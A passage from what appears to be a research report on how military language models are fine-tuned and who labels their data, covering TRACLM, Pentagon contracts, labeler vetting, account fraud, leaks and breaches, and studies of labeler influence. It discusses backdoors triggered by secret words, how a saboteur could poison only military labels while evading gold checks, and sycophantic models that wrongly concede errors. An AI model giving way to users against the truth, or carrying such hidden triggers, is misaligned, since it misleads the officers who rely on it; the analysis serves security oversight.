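The US Army's Research and Analysis Center built three generations of a language model, TRACLM, in-house. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the data in far more detail than Scale AI has published for Defense Llama. The center started with more than 4,300 unclassified documents from the Army's publishing office, which contained about 80 million tokens, or word fragments.

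For the first version, they trained a small open model to continue this text, with no instruction data. The second version started from Meta's Llama 2 and added about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs, which Ruiz and Sell attribute to OpenAI's GPT-4. None of the pairs was specific to the Army. If GPT-4 wrote them, they carried some of the preferences OpenAI's labelers had taught it, so those labelers influenced an Army model that was not built on an OpenAI model.

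The third version used about 500,000 new pairs drawn from Army documents. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, produced them in the following steps:

1. The software split the documents into short passages.
2. For each passage and each category of question, it prompted the model to write a question and answer.
3. It then prompted a model, apparently the same one, to grade the pair.
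4. If the pair fell below a quality threshold, the software tried again, up to ten times. It dropped passages that never produced an acceptable pair.

Ruiz and Sell then added about 300,000 pairs from an open-source dataset and trained another Mistral model on the whole collection. Training took 26 hours, or nearly 72 including the time to generate the pairs. The published outline has no step for a person to read the pairs. At one minute each, reading 500,000 pairs would take one person about four years of full-time work.

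The people who run this process still have a lot of influence, because they choose the documents, the question categories, the two prompts and the threshold. The Army knows who they are and can inspect the source passages. But it did not choose the people whose judgments shaped Mixtral, and more than a third of the final pairs came from the outside dataset.

The automated grader is also a weak second check. If Mixtral misunderstands a term in the doctrine, it may write a wrong answer and then approve it. Retrying makes this worse for difficult passages. Suppose every attempt on a passage is wrong and the grader accepts a wrong pair 10 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong pair in ten tries is 65 percent.

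Ruiz and Sell also list direct preference optimization among methods that reduce the need for people in training, but a person or a model still has to rank the responses in each pair.

### Tuning the leading laboratories' models

Much less is public about how the laboratories adapt their newest models for the military. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" without reporting who tuned them or on what data. The 2025 contracts set a goal of "iterative refinement" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Under them, the Pentagon may brief the laboratories on missions and threats and give them test questions for military uses. Test questions can affect a model even if nobody trains it on them, because developers may keep adjusting the model until it does well on them. The government redacted its descriptions of what it bought under later amendments, so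 it is unclear whether those purchases include instruction or preference data.

In one released document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI responded that the Pentagon had proposed this language in an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is unknown whether anyone trained a model to satisfy the clause. Doing so would require someone to decide which refusals were mistakes, much as Scale AI's labelers did.

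OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will not supply models without safety training and that cleared engineers and safety researchers will be involved. These commitments concern how OpenAI deploys and supervises the models, and do not specify who ranked the answers used in the safety training.

### Feedback from military users

Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that more than 1.3 million defense personnel used GenAI.mil in its first five months. The Pentagon knows who these users are but did not hire them as labelers. A user who clicks a rating button may be judging tone, speed or agreement with their own view, and no one else reviews the rating unless the developer arranges it.

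Defense Llama is the clearest public example of military use of language models influencing later training. Tadross said the model was developed partly in response to trials with combatant commands and the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, where his company found questions that existing models answered badly. Users' experience therefore helped set the aims of the fine-tuning, though DefenseScoop does not report that their individual ratings were included in the fine-tuning data. There appears to be no public record of whether GenAI.mil's suppliers train on users' prompts or ratings.

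If they do, the large number of users would protect common subjects better than rare ones. Thousands of other ratings would outweigh a hostile user's ratings on how to write a memo, but the same person might be one of only a few raters on a question about one type of submarine.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models could read classified material to answer a question but did not learn from it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would happen in accredited data centers, on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. Officials planned to test the approach first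 on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. Accounts of the plan mention surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as possible training material, but they do not identify who would turn such documents into questions and answers or rank the model's responses. If company staff rarely see the data, military personnel or another model would have to do most of that work.

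Since then, the Pentagon has announced wider use of the models but not the start of this training. On May 1 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and four other companies to put their AI on classified networks. In August it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Neither step requires training a model on classified data, and as of early October 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation that any company has begun such training.

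Public discussion of the plan has mostly concerned leaks. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to people without the right clearance. In April, Fortune (2026) described the agencies' wider problem as how to use AI without exposing confidential information. Clearances and accredited buildings address that problem, but they do less about wrong or hostile judgments already in the model when it arrives.

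### What later training can change

A clearance is a finding about a person, and it permits an engineer to work on the copied model. The engineer receives a file of numerical weights, each produced by many small adjustments. The file doesn't list the labels behind those adjustments or the people who made the labels, so the engineer can't act as a second person checking judgments that someone else made months earlier and that the engineer never sees.

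Even with an open model, the military would need the labels, the guidelines and a record of who made each choice to review the original judgments. Nvidia's open models can be inspected and modified for defense uses, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security. Access to the weights lets the military run its own tests and training.

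Later training can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Tadross's demonstration suggests that it can turn refusals into detailed answers. How far the earlier judgments survive depends partly on a setting in the training method. Direct preference optimization and the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback both penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the odds between two answers as follows:

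new odds = old odds × e^(g / β)

Here *g* is how much higher one answer scores than the other under the new preference data, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model recommends boarding the silent boat 90 percent of the time and reporting first 10 percent. Military labelers prefer reporting, with *g* equal to 1. If β is 0.5, reporting rises only to 45 percent, so boarding is still the more likely recommendation. If β is 0.1, reporting rises above 99.9 percent. If the military data contain nothing relevant to silent boats, *g* is 0 and the model still recommends boarding 90 percent of the time.

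Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. This can correct a fault nobody looked for or damage something that worked. Developers find out which only by testing, and they can test only the situations they think of. Cleared staff who tested the model thoroughly on ordinary military questions would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret word, because none of their prompts would contain the word.

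## What vetting labelers receive and how it has failed

The vetting labelers receive varies widely depending on who hires them. A cleared employee of a government contractor has undergone a background investigation and works in a known office. A platform worker whose rankings helped train a commercial base model may have passed only an automated identity check, and someone else may be doing the work under that worker's account.

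### Cleared labelers in Falls Church

The clearest example of the stricter vetting is *TS-SCI Cleared Data Annotator*, a job notice from Enabled Intelligence, which now holds NGA's Sequoia contract. For a project starting in September 2024, the company wanted people who already had a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence sources and methods. They also had to undergo a background investigation and work in the Falls Church, Virginia, office from Monday to Friday.

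The company asked for much less knowledge of the subject. Applicants had to be able to apply a guideline and pay close attention during repetitive work. A high school degree and previous labeling experience were desirable but not required, and the notice did not mention recognizing aircraft or vehicles. The company apparently teaches that skill later. Peter Kant, its founder and chief executive, said in Technical.ly's *Here’s how Enabled Intelligence plans to build an accessible workplace* that losing employees would be costly because they need so much training to learn what to look for. A labeler with a Top Secret clearance can't serve as the qualified second person that dual control requires until they finish that training.

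Kant told Technical.ly that he kept the work in the country because sending US government data overseas would be bad policy and bad politics, and also hurts quality. Classified or sensitive information, he said, can't go abroad at all. Bloomberg described one of his employees, 25-year-old Jordan Wright, outlining a Tupolev Tu-160 bomber parked at a Russian base. Wright drew hundreds of such outlines a day to train software for a US intelligence agency. He had grown up fascinated by military aviation, so he probably knew more about bombers than most image labelers.

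Bloomberg reported that the company had by then built three areas for classified material but still hoped to get clearances for many of its 25 employees, more than half of whom were neurodivergent. The article does not specify whether Wright had a clearance.

After winning Sequoia, the company doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. If that growth produced the 130 or so employees Observer counted, about 100 of them had arrived within weeks, and only about a quarter of the staff had enough experience to review a newcomer's labels. Some of the recruits came from a week-long boot camp and a paid internship that the company runs with Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities. A new Top Secret investigation normally takes months, so recruits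 without a clearance would have needed an interim one or started on unclassified data.

### What a clearance examines

The clearance process begins when an employer makes an applicant a conditional job offer and sponsors them. RAND, a research organization that studies US defense policy, describes the steps that follow. The applicant fills in a questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and an initial screening may lead to an interim clearance. Investigators then check the applicant's background and interview the applicant if the position requires it. An adjudicator decides whether the applicant is eligible, and the government enrolls eligible applicants in continuous vetting.

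The investigation examines a person's "loyalty, character, trustworthiness, and reliability," according to the U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines*. Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. RAND says adjudicators make an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person and resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

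Several of these guidelines are relevant to sabotage because a labeler with large debts, or with relatives whom a hostile government can threaten, is easier to recruit. A clearance should make such recruitment less likely, though there is little evidence of how much. A clearance also confirms the identity of the person entering labels.

Continuous vetting keeps checking people after they are hired, because people change. Investigators used to re-examine Top Secret holders every five years and Secret holders every ten (Vergun, 2021, *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*). By 2021, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had enrolled about 3.6 million cleared service members, civilians and contractors in automated checks. In Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025), an official put the number of enrolled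 clearance holders at roughly four million.

The automated checks cover credit and other financial records, arrests, foreign travel, terrorism watch lists and internal investigations by other federal agencies, according to Nextgov's *DOD Now Continuously Monitoring Clearance Holders’ Credit and Criminal Records* (2021). The FBI also keeps cleared people's fingerprints and reports changes to their criminal records in real time through a service that DCSA calls Rap Back. When a check produces an alert, DCSA first decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. Investigators then gather facts, and the agency may help the person fix the problem or may suspend or revoke the clearance.

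These records can show missed loan payments and arrests but not the labels a person produces, so they would not reveal that a labeler had left one type of vehicle unmarked. Continuous vetting might pick up another agency's investigation of the labeler, but somebody would have to notice the bad labels first. These checks also can't identify a labeler who is loyal, solvent and law-abiding but can't tell an armored carrier from a tractor.

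Checks on people without clearances are also expanding. The government's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a quarterly progress report, describes guidance for extending these checks to staff in low-risk, non-sensitive positions during fiscal 2027. If agencies include contractors' uncleared labelers, the checks would cover more of the people who handle unclassified imagery but would have the same limits.

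### The trade in Outlier accounts

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, hires remote workers to train language models. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people join Outlier and similar platforms. A worker submits a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, provides identity and tax documents, and sets up payment. An account that passes these steps is "ready to task." The process is largely automatic because these companies need to recruit many workers quickly.

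Outlier pays much more for work from a European or American account than from a Kenyan or Indian one, and this has created a market in accounts. Some workers buy an account, while others use one whose owner lives in a richer country and split the pay with the owner. To hide their location, workers use a residential proxy, a service that routes their traffic through an ordinary home connection in the account's country.

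The reporters at AlgorithmWatch tested this market in three ways:

- Posing as a Spanish resident, they let a man with a Kenyan number begin opening an account in their alias's name. Outlier sent a text message to the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification, and the reporters stopped there.
- They tried to buy an account for $70. The seller asked for another $30, then another $50, and never handed anything over.
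- They advertised for people to work on a Romanian account for 40 percent of its earnings. Several Kenyans replied, and two of them offered screenshots of work they had done on Canadian and Italian accounts.

The first two tests did not produce a working account. A forged or borrowed identity might have failed at the photo stage, and the seller may not have had an account to sell. The screenshots from the third test are better evidence that workers get past the check, although the reporters could not watch anyone at work.

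One man who answered the Romanian advertisement, called Mugo in the report, said he managed a team and that Outlier had "blocked my 40 accounts." AlgorithmWatch did not verify the number. It also doubted his claim to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, which had left Kenya in March 2024. If he was telling the truth, one person had controlled dozens of accounts that were supposed to belong to separate labelers, which would make agreement between labelers less meaningful, but Outlier had found all 40.

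The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly, but said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it uses behavioral signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany had noticed many more bans.

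The people in this market wanted higher wages and had a reason to label carefully. One told the reporters that good work kept an account open and poor work got it suspended. A saboteur would have the same reason to keep most labels accurate. The trade harms security mainly because the platform's records may identify the wrong person. If an investigator traced a group of false rankings to an account in Toronto, the account's owner might never have seen them. AlgorithmWatch names the US Army among Scale AI's customers but does not link any traded account to military data.

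### Spam and open files at Scale AI

Scale AI has also had trouble keeping out workers who submit worthless answers. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam, which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

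A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever." Clients wanted people with certain degrees, the manager said, but nobody verified that the workers had them. The team that assigned workers once sent the manager 800 spammers. Some people the company removed came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

The company's countermeasures included software that tries to detect chatbot text, and memos telling staff to reject or remove contributors from countries such as Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. The country rule excludes honest workers, and a dishonest worker can evade it by using a residential proxy to appear to be somewhere else.

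Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached a customer. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents show that a lot of spam entered Scale AI's system but not how much of it Google received or trained on. Gibberish is about the easiest kind of bad data to recognize, and a company with too few reviewers to catch it reliably would be even less likely to catch a well-written answer that is deliberately wrong.

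In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 documents totaling thousands of pages. They included at least seven confidential manuals for workers on fixing problems with Google's chatbot, and 700 prompts for an xAI project. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses beside notes such as "high quality" or "cheating."

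Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. If those included a guideline, a stranger could have changed the instructions for every labeler on the project without passing any identity check. Ticong does not specify which files were editable, and there is no report that anyone altered one. Scale AI said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing from the systems it manages.

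Scale AI also supplies the military. It told Observer that its team had worked for four years on the program that Enabled Intelligence took over. But the reports of spam and open files concern commercial clients and do not show that the same workers or systems handled government images.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its clients have included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor appears to vet applicants more closely than a basic sign-up form would, because it interviews them on video and keeps copies of their identity documents. Hackers reportedly stole these records in the spring of 2026.

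The attack on Mercor began outside the company, when a group called TeamPCP obtained the login of someone who maintained LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. On March 27 the group published two versions of the library that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. They stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor acknowledged that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

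How much the hackers took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, reports that about three terabytes were interview recordings and identity documents. The stolen files may also contain the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people and some clients' labeling protocols.

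By April 23 Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputed the claims, which it called speculative, and said it complied with the law. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business but was in talks to double its valuation.

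The hackers were outsiders, and the reports describe stolen data rather than altered labels. But the stolen records could help someone become an insider. A copy of a labeler's passport and a video of their face would make it easier to impersonate them on another platform. A foreign intelligence service could search the names and work histories for people to recruit, and learn from leaked protocols what reviewers look for. Collecting more information to vet labelers therefore also increases the harm a breach could do.

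### Whether anyone has sabotaged a military model

The cases at Outlier, Scale AI and Mercor involve fraud, poor supervision and theft. Neither the reports on these cases nor the public contracts and reporting on Maven describe a labeler deliberately corrupting a military model.

That is weak evidence that sabotage has never happened. A rented account would hide who entered the false labels, and an agency that found sabotage in a classified program might not announce it. The cases do show that the checks at some large suppliers of commercial training data have failed against people who were mostly trying to earn money and had far fewer resources than a hostile state.

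### Which rules reach labelers

US insider-threat rules cover only some labelers. The National Industrial Security Program governs companies that handle classified information. Its insider rules apply to the cleared people Enabled Intelligence sought in its notice, but not to an uncleared employee who labels unclassified imagery in the same building. The Defense Department's own insider-threat program may cover that employee if they hold a department credential. Neither program covers a worker in Nairobi who ranks chatbot answers for a commercial laboratory.

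Congress came closer in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, and the components it protects include the "data used in the development of such system." On a plain reading, that includes the preference data behind a commercial model the department buys.

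The framework does not clearly cover the people who made the data. Its insider-threat clause mentions the workforce of the Department of Defense, but not those of its suppliers. The security requirements apply to a "covered entity," which has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system. OpenAI or Google would qualify through its own contract, but a vendor that sells rankings only to OpenAI would not. The department could still require the laboratory to check its vendors, because the framework can include subjects beyond those Congress listed. But Congress also told the department to tailor the requirements narrowly and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

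These requirements do not bind contractors until the department writes the framework and adds it to its purchasing rules. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, a legal commentary, explains that the requirements would also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses how contractors protect regulated data. Section 1513 requires an update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework.

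A neighboring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide policy on AI security within the same 180 days and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The policy must address supply chain attacks and protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation." That wording fits a hacker better than a labeler, who is authorized to enter labels and can do harm by entering false ones. The section does not mention labelers or set a standard for vetting them.

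Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, 2026. The bill, now before the Senate, would require a company that supplies a frontier model to the department to report poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to attempts by a foreign adversary to influence or gain access to sensitive AI systems through insiders or compromised personnel. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of both houses.

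The bill would cover a base model's data even if a distant vendor had supplied it, because the reporting duty applies to any model that the contractor trained or provided. But the reporting period starts only when the contractor discovers the problem. A laboratory that doesn't know who ranked its model's answers may never discover it, and the reporting section doesn't require the laboratory to find out. None of these measures, enacted or proposed, expressly requires anyone to vet the people who labeled data for a commercial base model.

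### Whether to tell labelers what their work is for

A reporting duty is of little use if the people closest to the data cannot recognize a problem, and many of them don't know what their work is for. Figure Eight's labelers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and Appen hid its clients even from some managers.

Hiding the client's identity from workers does have a security benefit. Suppose a platform worker labels 10,000 items, 50 of them for a military client. If the worker can tell which ones, they can falsify only those 50 and still be right 99.5 percent of the time. If they can't, they would have to falsify about 5,000 items at random to spoil half of the military ones, and gold items, whose correct labels are already known, would soon expose them. Workers who don't know the client also can't reveal its plans, and a foreign intelligence service has more trouble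 identifying whom to recruit.

Secrecy helps only if workers can't guess the purpose of their work, and sometimes the data make it obvious. Kauffman worked out from desert footpaths that she might be helping to watch a border, and a labeler outlining a Russian bomber can tell that the work is military. Clients can also reveal who they are. Some of the supposedly anonymous manuals that Ticong describes still carried Google's branding. Secrecy therefore works best for generic material, such as trees, buildings and ordinary speech, and worst for images of weapons, where a targeted error could do the most harm.

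This secrecy takes away labelers' chance to refuse the work. Figure Eight's labelers marked images for Maven without knowing about the project, so they could not protest against it as Google's employees could. The stakes may be higher for a refugee who transcribes recordings in a language spoken in a war zone, because neighbors or armed groups could treat the work as spying. The refugee cannot weigh that danger without knowing who the client is.

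Uninformed labelers are also less likely to question a harmful instruction. Suppose someone changes a guideline so that every pickup with a covered bed is labeled military. A labeler who knows that the detector may help select targets might ask why so many farm trucks count as military, but one who believes the images will train traffic software has no reason to object. A platform worker who does object but doesn't know who the client is can complain only to the platform, which may have written the instruction.

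Dual control makes it harder to justify telling labelers nothing about the purpose of their work. The nuclear rule requires both people to understand the task's safety and security requirements, and two labelers who don't know what their labels are for cannot check each other's judgments when those depend on the purpose. An agency could instead give full information to vetted reviewers who see every label, and tell the first labelers only that the work is military and that they may decline it. Knowing the work is military would help a hostile labeler choose which items to falsify. That risk would be small if a qualified reviewer saw each item before it was used for training, and much larger if reviewers only sampled the work.

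## How ordinary labelers and their guidelines shape trained models

A labeler who passes every background check and follows the guideline faithfully can still affect a model, because many labeling tasks leave room for judgment and honest people judge differently. Whoever writes the guideline influences the model separately, by deciding for every item what makes one answer better than another, or who counts as a combatant. Most studies of trained models measure the two influences together.

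### Forty contractors and their instructions

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by tuning its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. The instruction data covered about 13,000 prompts, and the labelers ranked answers to about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. If the 40 had shared the work equally, each would have supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 of these comparisons.

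A small group of labelers often does much of the work. According to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), 20 people contributed 80 percent of the feedback in the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr later used. In another project, five people contributed half. On average, each of the 20 contributed 4 percent of the data and each of the five contributed 10 percent, enough for one person's habits to matter.

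The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50 percent agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, so screening had not made the main team more uniform.

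Carelessness doesn't explain all of this disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers who compared summaries agreed on only about 65 percent of the hardest pairs and 80 percent of the easiest. Where they had discussed the pairs, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also spread one person's opinion to the others, and the agreement rate doesn't show which happened.

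To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Nobody else could object to those rankings before training, so the arrangement fell well short of dual control.

To test what happens when the labelers change, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the omitted group 69.6 percent. The 2.8-point difference suggests that replacing some honest labelers with others from the same pool would change a reward model only a little. But everyone in the pool had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. A team of naval officers or a team from another country might differ much more, and an average over all topics could hide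 a large difference on a rare one.

The researchers also had a lot of influence over these labels. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own. Because of this selection, some of the labeler preferences the model learned were really the researchers' preferences.

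Ouyang and colleagues, rather than the labelers, decided what mattered most when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who thought the model should refuse a dangerous request was supposed to rank the refusal low during training and high in the final evaluation. The researchers wrote that more study was needed on how different instructions affect the data and the model's behavior.

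### Opinions in tuned models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it.

Their similarity score is 1 when a model's answers have the same distribution as a group's, and 0 when the two are at opposite ends of the scale. For a question with *N* ordered answers, it is:

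similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a question with four answers, if everyone in a group picks the first and a model always picks the second, *W* is 1 and the similarity is 0.67.

The following scores from Santurkar and colleagues compare two models trained without human feedback with two trained with it. OpenAI made davinci and text-davinci-003, and AI21 Labs made the other two.

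| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched every group less well than davinci did. Its similarity to very conservative people fell by 0.111 and its similarity to liberals by 0.053, so it ended up relatively closer to liberals. Part of the general decline came from the model typically giving a single answer more than 99 percent of the probability, while people within any group disagree. The AI21 models differ in the same direction, but by much less.

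OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, educated and well-paid groups. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. However, they warned against concluding that the labelers had caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or labelers behind its commercial models. They also relied on public descriptions to identify untuned models, and j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning.

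*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small language models with individual people who had judged online content. Llama-3.2-1B most resembled men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, while Qwen-1.5B was closer to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures. Such a resemblance is poor evidence of who labeled a model's data.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined reward models, which are a step closer to the labelers than the final language model. The reward models matched several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix these problems. The study measured existing reward models and did not retrain them with different labelers, so it does not establish the cause.

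### Agreement with the user

A model's tendency to agree with its user, which researchers call sycophancy, could matter more to a staff officer than the model's opinions about gun laws. If the officer in the patrol boat example already favors boarding, a sycophantic model may supply arguments for boarding instead of pointing out the risks.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

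"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether labelers encouraged models to agree with users. It uses 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the labeler's choice, and it correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labelers also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

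Training could magnify even a small preference. If labelers choose the agreeable one of two equally good answers 56 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a score 0.24 higher than the other. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β, the penalty for moving away from its starting point, is 0.1, the ideal-case formula for later training raises the agreeable answer's share to 92 percent. Real training is less predictable: when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

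A model is also often right to agree with a user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers 92 percent of the time.

They applied the grader to three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected comparisons from people in five countries. Many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user was right.

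The datasets differed most on some claims that called for correction. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, labelers favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when choosing a favorite chatbot than when asked to consider values. That is plausible, but the three projects also used different prompts and answers.

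### Who does the rating

Researchers can study labelers' discretion by giving them no definition of a good answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings collected this way from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the rater's background and stated views, so researchers can trace patterns in the ratings to the people who gave them.

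The participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and varied widely. The choice of labelers is therefore likely to matter more for questions such as when to use force than for questions about the range of a missile.

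Even without a guideline, instructions affected the data. Participants chose to have an open conversation, one about their values, or one about a controversial subject, and this choice significantly changed how varied their prompts were. Their backgrounds had some effect, but people of many backgrounds wrote about every topic.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that background matters less than one might expect. In the study, 550 people chose the better action in written scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. Across about 23,000 judgments, demographic groups chose actions displaying a given trait at similar rates. But similar averages do not guarantee agreement on individual cases, since two groups could each favor assertive action in half of the scenarios and still disagree about every one.

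Two teams of labelers can also have the same agreement rate but train a model to have opposite preferences. Suppose that 60 percent of one team would report the silent boat first and 40 percent would board it, while in another team the proportions are reversed. In either team, two labelers chosen at random would agree 52 percent of the time. Yet a reward model trained on the first team's choices would score reporting 0.41 points higher than boarding, and one trained on the second team's choices would do the reverse. If a contractor reports only the agreement rate, the customer can't tell which action the labelers preferred.

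### Changing only the guideline

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the guideline author's influence. They used an AI judge instead of human labelers to score answers against a written rubric, so they could change the instructions without changing the judge.

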